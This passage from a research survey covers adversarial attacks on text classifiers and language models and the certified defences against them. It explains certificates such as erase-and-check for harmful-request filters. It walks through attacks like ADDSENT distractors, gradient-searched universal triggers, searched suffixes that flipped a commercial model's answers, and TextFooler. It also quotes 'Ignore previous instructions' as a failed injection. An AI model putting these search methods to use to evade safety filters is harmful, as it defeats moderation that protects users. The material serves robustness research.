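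The same argument covers text added elsewhere, as long as the method tries every deletion that could undo the attack. Kumar and colleagues consider "insertion", where the attacker adds a single block at any position, and "infusion", where the attacker adds tokens scattered anywhere in the text. A suffix is a block at the end, and a block is a set of adjacent tokens, so a guarantee against infusion also covers insertion and suffixes. But the number of versions to check grows very quickly. The counts below are for a text that is 100 tokens long when it arrives, and leave out the check of the full text.

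| What the attacker may have added | Shortened versions to check |
|---|---|
| A suffix of up to 20 tokens | 20 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens, anywhere | 1,810 |
| Up to 3 scattered tokens | 166,750 |
| Up to 20 scattered tokens | More than $5 \times 10^{20}$ |

The certified accuracy on harmful requests is the filter's accuracy on those requests before any attack. Kumar and colleagues measured 92% on 520 requests when they prompted the language model Llama 2 to act as the filter, and 100% on 120 requests with DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task. With only 120 requests, a perfect result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.5%.

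The method's guarantee comes with more false alarms and computing time, because the filter has to check every version and could wrongly flag any of them. Suppose the filter wrongly flagged one safe version in 1,000 and its errors were independent. Checking 20 versions would then flag about 2% of safe texts, while checking 1,810 would flag about 84%. Real errors aren't independent, and Kumar and colleagues reduced them by training DistilBERT on fragments of safe requests. It then labelled 98.3% of safe requests correctly when checking for inserted blocks of up to 30 tokens.

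Those safe requests averaged 14 tokens, yet checking for up to six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per request. A 14-token request has 6,475 versions with one to six tokens removed, and a 100-token text has about 1.27 billion. Kumar and colleagues also tried checking a random 30% of the versions. This took under 0.03 seconds per request and caught more than 90% of the suffix attacks they tested, but it no longer provides the proof.

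Erase-and-check depends on a label that a single offending part can justify. It labels a text harmful if even one version with tokens deleted is judged harmful, however many others are judged harmless. Kumar and colleagues calculated that if a majority of the versions had to be harmful instead, the guarantee could cover a suffix of at most half the maximum number of deleted tokens. With up to 20 tokens deleted, it would cover at most ten instead of 20. The original rule would make little sense for sentiment, because deleting the second half of "The first act is dull, but the rest is superb" leaves a negative review.

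The proof also requires that the original request still be there in full. If the attacker misspells a word in it, no deletion can restore the original, so the filter isn't guaranteed to flag any of the versions. Kumar and colleagues leave attacks that change the original request for future work.

### Proofs against substitutions

Certificates for word substitution start from a list of permitted replacements for each word. If each word in a 100-word text has ten synonyms, and the attacker may change any number of words, there are $11^{100}$, or about $10^{104}$, possible versions, which is too many to check one by one.

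In 2019, Robin Jia and colleagues used interval bound propagation to cover every version of a text that synonym swaps can produce, all at once. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers. The method finds a range for each number wide enough to include the word and all its synonyms, then calculates how far the network's score for each label could move if every number varied freely within its range. If the correct label's lowest possible score is still above the highest possible score of every other label, no combination of synonyms can change the result.

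The ranges also include combinations of numbers that match no real word, so the method often fails to certify texts that are safe. Training a network to pass the test also makes it less accurate. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) report in *S-GBT* that interval training reduced the accuracy of one type of network on film reviews from 89.7% to 81.7%, and of another from 89.1% to 77.6%. Under three substitution attacks, these networks kept accuracies of about 76% and 68% respectively, while networks with standard training fell below 3%.

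More recent work tries to limit how sensitive the network is to its inputs. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, calculate a number $M_{ij}$, the fastest rate at which output $i$ can change as input number $j$ changes. If a substitution shifts each input number by $\delta_j$, then

$$|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)| \leq \sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|$$

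Training keeps these rates small. *S-GBT* adds a second term, which limits how quickly the rates themselves can change.

These inequalities are proven, but the headline results are not. Bouri and Saoud report a "certified robust accuracy" of 84.3% on film reviews, and Bouri and colleagues report 90.7% on questions from Yahoo! Answers. Both numbers match the accuracy under one attack, PSO, in the results table of *S-GBT*. They show that this attack usually failed, but they don't rule out a more effective one. The 90.7% figure also covers only questions that the model answered correctly before the attack. The model's accuracy without an attack was 63.3%, so under attack it answered only about 57% of all questions correctly.

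Another weakness of most substitution certificates, Bouri and Saoud point out, is that the defender has to know which synonyms the attacker will use. The proof does not cover replacements missing from the defender's list, or any change in the text's length, including added words.

### Proofs that cover additions and edits together

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) observe in *CERT-ED* that a certificate limited to substitutions does not hold if an attacker inserts even one word. Their method covers insertions, deletions and substitutions together. It deletes each word with a fixed probability $p$, for example 0.9, and classifies the remaining text. It repeats this thousands of times and returns the most common label.

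Suppose an attacker has replaced $r$ words. With probability $p^r$, the random deletions remove all of them, and the remaining fragment could equally have come from the original text. The share of votes for any label can therefore differ between the two texts by at most $1 - p^r$. If the leading label has a share of $\mu_1$ and the runner-up has $\mu_2$, the leader is safe against any mixture of edits up to

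$$r = \left\lfloor \log_p\left(1 - \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{2}\right) \right\rfloor$$

With $p = 0.9$ and shares of 0.95 and 0.05, the limit is five edits. It rises to 21 if the attacker can only insert words, because the text still contains the whole original. With probability $p^r$, the deletions remove every inserted word and leave a fragment of the original. The runner-up's share on the original is therefore at most $0.05/0.9^r$, which stays below half for up to 21 insertions.

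The limit of 21 applies to a text that has already arrived, and guarantees that the original would have received the same label. If the shares of 0.95 and 0.05 come from the original instead, the formulas in *CERT-ED* guarantee its label against only six future insertions. This limit is lower because the deletions often leave at least one inserted word in place, and the proof has to assume that any such word can change the result. A text that contains the whole original therefore gives strong evidence of how the classifier would have labelled the original, but this doesn't make the classifier much harder to attack with added text.

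Huang and colleagues tested the method with RoBERTa, a widely used language model. The table gives accuracy without an attack and the median number of edits that the proof covers.

| Dataset | Average length | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with random deletion | Median edits covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 38 words | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 231 words | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
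| Spam-assassin (emails) | 228 words | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 words | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
| SatNews (satirical news) | 385 words | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

Six edits are too few to add a sentence of ordinary length to a 228-word email. Deleting 99% of the words raises the median for emails to 25 edits but reduces accuracy to 84.2%.

Long texts can lose a larger share of their words than short ones and still be recognisable, so *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) increases the deletion rate with the length of the text. Compared with earlier certified methods, this raised the average number of edits covered by the proof by more than 50% and lowered ordinary accuracy by at most two percentage points. The paper also reports that the median number of altered texts covered rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. This corresponds to four or five more edits, since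 each extra edit adds six or seven orders of magnitude in the results of *CERT-ED*.

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) offers separate certificates for synonym substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion. It measures how far words move and how much the numbers representing them change, rather than counting edits. The results look very strong. On film reviews, BERT's ordinary accuracy was 91.5% and its certified accuracy against insertion was 90.8%.

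But *CERT-ED* proves that these certificates do not cover even one arbitrary insertion or deletion in a text of more than two words. In a text of $n$ word positions, inserting a word at the beginning moves every later word by one place. The method counts this as a total movement of $2(n-1)$, but it can certify a movement of at most $n$. Adding the word at the end avoids the movement, but an arbitrary new word still changes the numbers by more than the reported certificates allow. The 90.8% therefore applies to a much narrower set of changes than the word "insertion" suggests.

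### What proofs leave open about natural text

A certificate covers changes to a text up to a set size, which is only a rough guide to how much the meaning changes. *AdaptDel* describes edit distance as a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning. Deleting "not" from "I would not watch this again" takes one edit and reverses the opinion. If a classifier is certified against two edits on that review, it must give both versions the same label and therefore misclassify one of them. *CERT-ED* suggests that the importance of single words such as "not" may explain why random deletion reduced accuracy more on film reviews than on other texts.

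A faithful paraphrase may change 30 words without changing the true label, which puts it far outside a limit of two or six edits. Synonym lists track meaning somewhat better than edit limits do, but a word that is a good replacement in one sentence may be wrong in another, and no proof about the network can show that the list is right.

Erase-and-check needs no measure of similarity for added text, because it looks for the original text. The method still assumes that a harmful request remains harmful after the addition. That is usually a safe assumption for a request to build a bomb, but less safe for a quoted insult followed by a condemnation. *Text-CRS* says that inserting irrelevant sentences makes it hard to preserve the original meaning. It also reports that ChatGPT judged 73% of successful attacks of several kinds, most of them edits, to be similar in meaning to the originals. This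 is one 2023 model's judgement, and similarity in meaning is not the same as having the same true label, but the result suggests that many supposed attacks may have changed the meaning.

Proofs also give equal weight to every permitted text, however unlikely anyone is to write it. Most of the $2.7 \times 10^{13}$ three-token suffixes are gibberish. If a method fails to certify a text, the only dangerous additions may be strings that a moderator would spot at once, or there may be none. Only experiments can measure how often classifiers fail on comments, sentences and rewordings that a person might plausibly write.

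## Experiments that add text to the input

The best-known experiment on added text tested question answering rather than classification. Jia and Liang used SQuAD, a set of 107,785 questions that people wrote about paragraphs from Wikipedia. Each answer is a stretch of words in the paragraph. The best system at the time had an F1 of 84.7, not far below the human score of 91.2. Jia and Liang doubted that these systems understood the paragraphs, because many of the questions can be answered by simply matching words. To test this, they added one sentence to the end of each paragraph and checked whether the systems still found the answer.

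### Distractors that resemble the question

Their main attack, ADDSENT, writes a distractor in four steps. Take the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. ADDSENT changes the question so that the new sentence can't answer the original one. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. Here "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
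2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a list covering 26 types. In this case the fake answer is "Central Park".
3. It uses about 50 grammatical rules to turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowd workers each correct the statement's grammar, and three others throw out any version that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the real answer.

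ADDSENT then tries each surviving sentence on the target system and keeps the one that lowers its performance the most. This takes at most a handful of queries. A variant, ADDONESENT, picks one of the surviving sentences at random, so it needs no access to the system.

ADDANY adds a sequence of words that doesn't have to be grammatical. It starts with ten random common words and goes through the positions in random order. At each position, it tries 20 other common words and every word in the question, then keeps whichever word most reduces the system's expected F1. To calculate expected F1, the attacker needs the probability that the system assigns to each possible answer, and one question can take thousands of queries. ADDCOMMON works the same way but tries only common words.

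Jia and Liang ran all four attacks on two versions each of BiDAF and Match-LSTM, two neural question-answering systems, using 1,000 questions.

| Added text | Access needed | Mean F1 of the four systems |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75.7 |
| ADDONESENT | None | 43.4 |
| ADDSENT | A few queries | 31.3 |
| ADDCOMMON | Many queries, with probabilities | 46.1 |
| ADDANY | Many queries, with probabilities | 6.7 |

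They ran the two grammatical attacks on twelve more systems. Across all sixteen, ADDSENT reduced the mean F1 from 75.4 to 36.4, and no system scored above 47. ADDONESENT, which adds a randomly chosen sentence and requires no access to the system, reduced the mean to 46.6, about three quarters of the drop caused by ADDSENT.

People coped much better. Their F1 fell from 92.6 to 89.2 under ADDONESENT and to 79.5 under ADDSENT. The ADDSENT figure is misleading because it counts the worst result from up to five versions of a paragraph, and with five groups of people answering, one group will often make a mistake for unrelated reasons. When people made a new error under ADDSENT, they took their answer from the added sentence in only 27.3% of cases, compared with 96.6% of the systems' failures. Jia and Liang also read 100 of the sentences that had made one system answer wrongly and found only one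 that could pass as a real answer to the question.

The distractors worked best when they closely resembled the question. Changing one word matters more in a short question, where it can make the distractor irrelevant. Of the questions on which one BiDAF system withstood the attack, 32.7% had eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8% of those on which it failed. The system also did better when the original paragraph repeated a phrase from the question word for word. Both patterns suggest that the system selected the sentence that shared the most words with the question.

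Resemblance also helps to explain why ADDSENT's distractors transferred between systems, since they exploited a tendency that all the networks had learned from the same task. Whichever of the four systems ADDSENT targeted, its sentences reduced the F1 of the others to between 31 and 41. ADDANY's gibberish strings transferred less well, and seem to have exploited peculiarities of one network. Those made for the stronger BiDAF system cut its F1 to 2.7 but left the two Match-LSTM systems at about 50.

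### What retraining taught the system

Jia and Liang then retrained BiDAF on the original data plus a distractor for each question. To save money, they took these distractors directly from the third step, without using crowd workers. The retraining seemed to work very well. It raised the F1 under ADDSENT from 34.8 to 70.4 and lowered it by less than a point on ordinary paragraphs.

Jia and Liang then moved the distractor to the front of the paragraph and used a different set of fake answers, for example "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean" for a person. The retrained system's F1 was 39.2, only slightly better than the 34.3 of a system trained without distractors. They concluded that the retrained system had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. Because they changed the position and the fake answers together, the test can't show which shortcut mattered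 more.

ADDSENT also worked against BERT, a stronger language model. In tests by Wang and colleagues, it lowered BERT's F1 by 36 points, from 88.6 to 52.6, and that of their version of BiDAF by 39 points, from 70.6 to 32.0.

### Universal triggers

Wallace and colleagues brought concatenation to sentiment and inference with universal triggers, which use the same few words on every input. To find a three-word trigger, they put "the the the" in front of a batch of reviews and then improve the words one at a time. If $e_i$ is the vector, or list of numbers, that represents the trigger's $i$-th word, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss for the label the attacker wants, the most promising replacement is the word whose vector $e'$ minimises

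$$(e' - e_i)^\top \nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}$$

where $\nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}$ is the gradient, averaged over the batch. This estimates the effect of every word in the vocabulary without running the network on each one. The search tests the most promising candidates on the batch, keeps the best, and repeats the process for the other positions. Howe and colleagues' suffix attacks on trained classifiers use a similar search.

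Wallace and colleagues attacked a neural classifier of film-review sentiment, using a word list to keep opinion words such as "amazing" out of the triggers. They also attacked inference models by putting a single word in front of the hypothesis. The table gives the accuracy of the sentiment classifier and of one inference model, ESIM, for each true label.

| True label | Trigger | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
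|---|---|---|---|
| Positive review | zoning tapping fiennes | 86.2% | 29.1% |
| Negative review | comedy comedy blutarsky | 86.6% | 23.6% |
| Entailment | nobody | 89.5% | 0.03% |
| Neutral | nobody | 84.6% | 0.5% |
| Contradiction | joyously | 86.3% | 73.3% |

Longer triggers reduced accuracy more. On positive reviews, the best single word reduced it to 46%, and the best ten words reduced it to 13%. The inference triggers also transferred to a third model not used in the search, where "Nobody" reduced accuracy on entailment from 90.9% to 0.5%.

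The inference triggers exploited patterns in SNLI, the dataset used to train these models. Some words appear in its hypotheses mostly under one label, and "nobody" is one of the words most strongly associated with contradiction. The models had learned these associations so thoroughly that an attacker hardly needed to search for triggers. Wallace and colleagues put words typical of contradictions in the dataset, such as "no", "tv" and "naked", in front of hypotheses that followed from their premises. Each word alone reduced one model's accuracy to below 4%.

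True contradictions were much harder to flip. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models predict entailment when the hypothesis shares many words with the premise. A fixed trigger can't create that overlap, because the attacker chooses it without seeing the premise.

Some of the inference errors may not be real errors, because the added word can change what the hypothesis claims. Putting "sad", another of the strongest triggers, in front of "People are outdoors" gives "Sad people are outdoors", which no longer follows from a premise that mentions only people in a park. In front of "A man is outdoors", the same word is just noise. The figures for triggers like "sad" and "scared" therefore somewhat overstate the models' weakness. This is a smaller problem for "championship", which rarely forms a sensible claim with the words after it but still reduced accuracy on entailment to below 1%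 on all three models. The tautologies that Naik and colleagues added to inference pairs avoid the problem entirely.

Sentiment triggers raise the same doubt if the attacker may use opinion words. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, repeated the search on the same kind of film reviews without excluding such words. The trigger "sucks lifeless lifeless" cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91.0% to 8.6%. They then favoured grammatical phrases to make triggers harder to detect, and got accuracy as low as 4% with phrases such as "irredeemably disgusting garbage". But many people would no longer call a review positive if it opened with that phrase. Even "bad bad bad", which needs no search, reduced accuracy to 37.8%. The nonsense triggers of Wallace and colleagues have a weaker effect but are better evidence, because "zoning tapping fiennes" expresses no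 opinion. A trigger could in principle read naturally and leave the correct label unchanged. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) also reports successful triggers that look natural to people, but looking natural doesn't show that they leave the label unchanged.

### Overstability or oversensitivity

In Jia and Liang's account, small perturbations of images expose oversensitivity, and added sentences expose overstability. The nonsense triggers are hard to fit into this account, and whether it holds depends on which two texts are compared.

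Suppose a system answers "Central Park" after reading the distractor about NBC. The system is overstable when the distractor is compared with a sentence that answers the question about ABC, because the system treats the two alike despite their different meanings. It is oversensitive when the paragraph with the distractor is compared with the original paragraph, because its answer changes although the correct answer is the same.

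Jia and Liang's description is more useful for distractors. It identifies the mistake as failing to distinguish the network in the added sentence from the one in the question, and it predicts that distractors will work better the more they resemble the question. The results on short and long questions support this prediction.

"Zoning tapping fiennes" does not closely resemble a sentence of criticism that the classifier should have distinguished it from. The classifier reacts to words that should not matter, so only oversensitivity describes the error. The same is true of ADDCOMMON, which reduced the mean F1 by almost 30 points using common words chosen without regard to the question. ADDANY is an intermediate case because its strings are meaningless but include many words from the question.

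The model shows both weaknesses in its response to "Nobody", because it is oversensitive to the word and overstable towards the grammar around it. The word often signals a contradiction, as in "Nobody is outdoors", and the model should respond to it there. But it wrongly responds just as strongly when the word stands unattached in front of a complete sentence.

Changing the order of the added words is one way to test whether a model only counts suspicious words, because order would then make no difference. Wallace and colleagues shuffled triggers built for question answering, and the average success rate dropped, although the best shuffled versions came close to the original. Liu and colleagues found an even stronger dependence on order in Jev, the commercial decision model. Their nine prepared suffixes changed 43% of answers, but no version with words removed or reordered changed more than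 4%. A model that responds to only one arrangement of these words is reacting to details that carry no information about the document, rather than confusing similar meanings.

### Sentences written for one review

T3, the method of Wang and colleagues, writes a separate sentence for each text, in this case restaurant and shop reviews from Yelp. It takes a sentence from the review, turns it into vectors, and changes these slightly until the classifier gives the rating the attacker wants. If $z$ stands for the sentence's vectors and $z^*$ for the change, T3 minimises

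$$\lVert z^* \rVert + c\, f(z + z^*)$$

The first term keeps the change small, the second is low when the attack succeeds, and $c$ sets the balance between them. A network that follows the original sentence's grammatical structure then turns the new vectors back into words, and T3 adds the result to the start of the review. In one example, "I had an emergency situation" becomes "I had an appalled situation".

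Wang and colleagues tried to make two classifiers, BERT and an older network called SAM, give five stars to reviews with fewer than three and one star to reviews with more than three. The table shows how often each attack produced the intended rating. In the limited-access columns, the results for T3 and the gradient-based attack Seq2Sick come from sentences generated against the other classifier.

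| Attack | BERT, full access | BERT, limited access | SAM, full access | SAM, limited access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T3 | 99.0% | 49.9% | 95.6% | 51.6% |
| Seq2Sick | 97.4% | 21.8% | 93.3% | 33.3% |
| TextFooler | – | 4.2% | – | 11.3% |

The last row shows TextFooler, a manipulation attack that normally replaces important words in the original text with synonyms. Wang and colleagues let it edit only the sentence added in front of the review, so that all three methods faced the same conditions. The comparison fairly tests ways to write an added sentence, but it does not show that adding text works better than editing the review itself.

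The second measure, the share of reviews that received any wrong rating, can also mislead because it includes errors the classifier makes without an attack. TextFooler scored 31.8% on BERT by this measure, but BERT had already given the wrong rating to 29.7% of reviews before any attack, so nearly all of TextFooler's apparent success seems to be errors BERT would have made anyway.

The true label is less certain than in the SQuAD experiment. On samples of 100 original and 100 attacked reviews, human accuracy fell from 95% to 82%. With samples of that size, the real fall could be anywhere from about 4 to 22 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra length, about 12 tokens, made the task harder. Some of the added sentences may also have changed the review's overall sentiment, because T3 doesn't seem to exclude opinion words. Even if changed labels caused the whole 13-point fall, about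 86% of the attacks on BERT with full access would still be fair, so the main finding would hold.

T3 also has a version that changes the vector for the whole sentence instead of the vectors for individual words. People judged its sentences better written in about two thirds of comparisons, but it was much less effective: BERT still rated 36.3% of the reviews correctly, compared with 0.7% under the word version.

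Changed labels are a far more serious problem in *Semantic Stealth* (Roa, Mahbub and colleagues, 2024), which used language models to write the added text. The target was a DistilBERT model trained to classify IMDB film reviews. A language model proposes likely next tokens, the attack picks the one that most increases the classifier's error, and the process repeats until the addition is 50 tokens long. The attacker needs to see only the classifier's confidence scores.

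One version prompted the language model to continue the review, and another prompted it to paraphrase the review without changing its meaning. The language model proposed up to 5 or up to 20 tokens at each step. Roa and colleagues then used Vader, a simple rule-based sentiment tool, to check whether each successful addition was neutral or had the same sentiment as the review. The last column is the product of the two percentages, which is the share of all reviews for which the attack worked and the addition passed this check.

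| Version | Reviews | Attack success | Successful additions that passed the check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue, 20 options | Positive | 89.0% | 23.6% | 21.0% |
| Continue, 20 options | Negative | 92.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Paraphrase, 20 options | Positive | 79.6% | 45.5% | 36.2% |
| Paraphrase, 20 options | Negative | 85.2% | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| Paraphrase, 5 options | Positive | 27.2% | 61.8% | 16.8% |
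| Paraphrase, 5 options | Negative | 35.0% | 18.9% | 6.6% |

For negative reviews, the success rate thus falls from 92% to less than 1%. The attack usually worked by adding praise, sometimes just the word "perfect" several times in a row. Vader makes mistakes, and it scored only the added text, so a little praise after a long complaint would fail the check even if the review remained clearly negative. The last column is therefore approximate, and the true share of fair attacks could well be higher. But the gap is too large to ignore, and any study that adds text to sentiment inputs and reports only a success rate could have the same problem.

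### Where the added text goes

On systems without a defence, attacks work well at both the start and the end of a text. Moving Jia and Liang's distractor to the front, with new fake answers, changed the F1 of the ordinary BiDAF system by only half a point. Wallace and colleagues built their question-answering triggers for the front of the paragraph, but many still worked at the end. Moving the trigger for "why" questions there raised its success rate from 31.6% to 37.4%.

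Wang and colleagues also generated sentences to attack one BERT model and inserted them at three positions, including the middle, in texts given to another BERT model with different weights. A stronger attack gives a higher number for sentiment and a lower F1 for question answering.

| Task and version of T3 | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, word version (success) | 82.0% | 67.8% | 73.9% |
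| Sentiment, sentence version (success) | 21.7% | 17.4% | 22.0% |
| Question answering, word version (F1) | 36.3 | 43.4 | 36.4 |
| Question answering, sentence version (F1) | 47.0 | 56.7 | 52.0 |

The middle was the weakest position in all four rows. Wang and colleagues suggest that BERT attends more to the two ends of a text. Part of the difference could come from how they built the sentences, since they used T3 to write sentiment sentences for the start and question-answering sentences for the end. But this can't explain why the middle was also worse than the end for sentiment sentences, and worse than the start for question-answering sentences.

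The sentiment results may understate the effect of adding text at the end, because BERT read only the first 512 tokens of each review and would have missed a sentence added to the end of a longer one. Adding text in the middle was only modestly less effective, and an infix still produced the intended rating in about two thirds of cases with the word version. These results come from BERT alone, and a newer model could respond differently.

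### Current language models

Some of the older findings hold better than others for the language models of 2025 and 2026. Distractors and random text now do less harm on average, although they still change some answers. Text that an attacker finds by searching against the model is still effective.

The worst results in recent work on distractors come from an unfair test, although the work can look like a repeat of ADDSENT. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) tested whether a language model could find a numeric code among up to 100 distracting sentences. When the distractors differed from the correct sentence only in the number, accuracy fell to between 0% and 7%. Even one such sentence among 50 distractors reduced it to 67%. But if a text gives two different numbers for the same code, a careful human can't tell which is right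 either. Jia and Liang's crowd workers would have rejected these sentences as contradicting the answer.

The closer parallel to ADDSENT is a distractor about something similar, such as a "backup code". In *Context Poisoning*, accuracy stayed at 100% regardless of how many of these distractors the input contained. The task was very simple and each condition had 15 trials, so this is weak evidence that distractors are now harmless, especially on harder tasks. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports from earlier studies that one irrelevant passage can reduce accuracy by up to 30%, with greater losses when the passage resembles the question.

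Meaningless text barely affects the overall accuracy of the better models. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of questions from four benchmarks, two of which are multiple choice and so resemble classification. The accuracy of GPT-5.5 changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on any benchmark, and that of GPT-5.4 by at most 2.1. By comparison, ADDCOMMON lowered the F1 of the 2017 systems by almost 30 points with ten common words, although those words were selected to lower the score.

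The averages conceal changes in both directions, however. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang asked each question 20 times with the made-up words and 20 times without them, to estimate the model's chance of answering correctly in each case. If $\Delta_i$ is the change for question $i$, they define instability over $N$ questions as

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

so that gains and losses can't cancel out. They also measured the average loss on the worst-affected tenth of questions, and corrected both measures for chance variation. The table gives the results for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark.

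| Model | Accuracy without added text | Change in accuracy | Instability | Loss on the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

Even ten tokens of made-up words had some effect, and conversations about other questions caused more instability than random words. Letting the models reason before answering helped. When GPT-4.1 reasoned step by step, its loss on the worst tenth of MMLU-Pro questions fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points.

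Random text is a poor attack because the attacker can't tell in advance which questions it will affect. The affected questions also differed between models, with an average correlation of zero on MMLU-Pro, so an attacker would learn little about one model by testing the text on another. But an attacker who can query the target could keep trying different random texts, as in Howe and colleagues' random-suffix attack.

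Irrelevant text can also push answers in one direction, which helps an attacker more than random errors do. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) added unrelated text to yes-or-no questions about images. Accuracy generally fell, and in most settings the models answered "yes" less often. The effect was usually larger when the prompt presented the text as possibly related to the image. The same shift would let more harmful content past a classifier that answers "yes" when it finds something harmful, though the experiment did not test such a classifier.

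Added text has a much greater effect when it is found by search. Liu and colleagues first tried ordinary injected instructions on Jev, including "Ignore previous instructions" and a forged copy of the model's answer. None of them changed a correct answer in 10,240 paired tests on emails. They then searched for a suffix and found the seven-token "question: is 'no' accurate". Jev had given a probability of 0.99 that one long email mentioned a machine learning course. With the suffix added, it gave a probability of 0.77 that the email did not.

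The suffix contains no command and doesn't mention machine learning or courses. Eight of the nine suffixes that Liu and colleagues prepared for whole datasets contain "no" or "false", which suggests that they work by mentioning the wrong answer rather than by adding information about the document. The suffixes changed 67% of answers about patents but only 10% of answers about news articles or the abstracts of scientific papers.

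These suffixes resemble the 2019 triggers, but the attacker needed less access to the model to find them. Wallace and colleagues used gradients from a small network trained for one task, while Liu and colleagues saw only the probabilities that a commercial model returned. In *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025) used gradients from open language models to train a single suffix across several tasks, including sentiment, inference and paraphrase. The suffix reduced the models' accuracy even though they kept the label names out of it.

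Liu and colleagues left sentiment out of their totals because banning a short list of words cannot ensure that a review keeps its true label. The high success rates on reviews are therefore harder to trust than those on news or patents.

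## Experiments that edit the existing text

An attacker who edits a text usually starts by finding the words the classifier relies on most. According to Bouri and Saoud, the most widely adopted kind of attack on text replaces those words with synonyms. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presents the best-known example, TextFooler, which needs only the classifier's labels and confidence scores.

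### Word substitution step by step

TextFooler works through a text in four steps.

1. It deletes each word in turn, queries the classifier, and records how much the confidence in the correct label falls. If $F_Y(X)$ is the confidence in the correct label $Y$ for text $X$, and $X_{\setminus w_i}$ is the text without the word $w_i$, the importance of that word is $F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})$. If the deletion changes the label, the score also includes the rise in confidence in the new label. TextFooler then leaves out function words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them would spoil the grammar.
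2. Starting with the most important word, it collects up to 50 possible replacements from a set of word vectors in which synonyms lie close together. Each replacement needs a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original word, where 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction.
3. It discards any replacement that is a different part of speech. It also discards those that change the text too much, as judged by a sentence encoder, a network that turns a whole text into one vector.
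4. It queries the classifier with each remaining version. If any version changes the label, TextFooler returns the one closest in meaning to the original. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers the confidence most and moves on to the next word.

One film reviewer complained that the characters were in "contrived situations" and "totally" estranged from reality. TextFooler replaced these words with "engineered circumstances" and "fully", which changed the classifier's label.

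Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each dataset. The table gives the results for BERT, the strongest of their target models.

| Dataset | Average length | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (one-sentence film reviews) | 20 words | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| AG News (news topics) | 43 words | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
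| Yelp (business reviews) | 152 words | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 215 words | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Fake news detection | 885 words | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| SNLI (inference) | 8 words | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |

On average, the percentages of words changed amount to about three words in a one-sentence review, 13 in an IMDB review, and 100 in a news article. The number of queries grows with the length of the text because the ranking alone takes one query per word.

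Much of the attack's success comes from the ranking. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy stayed at 68.3% on MR and 80.8% on AG News. Edits also tend to work only on the classifier they were made for. BERT correctly classified 87.9% of the IMDB reviews that fooled an LSTM, an older type of network, and the LSTM correctly classified 85.1% of those that fooled BERT. This is a weakness for an attacker who can't query the target. By contrast, the text that Wallace and colleagues added often worked on other models too.

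The fake news figure also combines two very different tasks. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the classifier call a real article fake, but much harder to make it call a fake article real, which is what someone spreading false stories needs.

More recent attacks often need fewer edits. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), most successful attacks on misinformation classifiers replaced only one word. Among successes with one to three changes, BiLSTM, an older network, was the most vulnerable, followed by BERT and then RoBERTa. The order reversed at four or more changes, which suggests an attacker can still fool the stronger models by editing more of the text. *SEP-Attack* (2026) prepares its attacks without relying on the target and reports success rates close to 100% on IMDB against BERT and two older networks, so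 poor transfer is a limit of TextFooler rather than of all attacks that edit existing text.

### Whether the edits keep the meaning

The main objection to these results is that many of the edited texts no longer mean what the originals meant. Jin and colleagues checked samples of 100 texts and found that human labels for the original and edited versions agreed 92% of the time for film reviews and 85% for inference. They also described some failures, such as a hypothesis in which "kid" became "girl". The premise mentioned only a kid, so the hypothesis no longer followed from it, and a classifier that changed its answer to "neutral" was right.

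Later checks were harsher. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, proposed four possible requirements for an attack:

- The text keeps its meaning.
- The edits add no grammatical errors.
- The edited text shares enough characters with the original.
- Readers don't suspect that anyone has altered it.

Whether an attack needs to preserve meaning, preserve grammar or avoid suspicion depends on the attacker's situation. TextFooler and an earlier attack based on genetic search were designed to do all three, so Morris and colleagues tested them against those standards.

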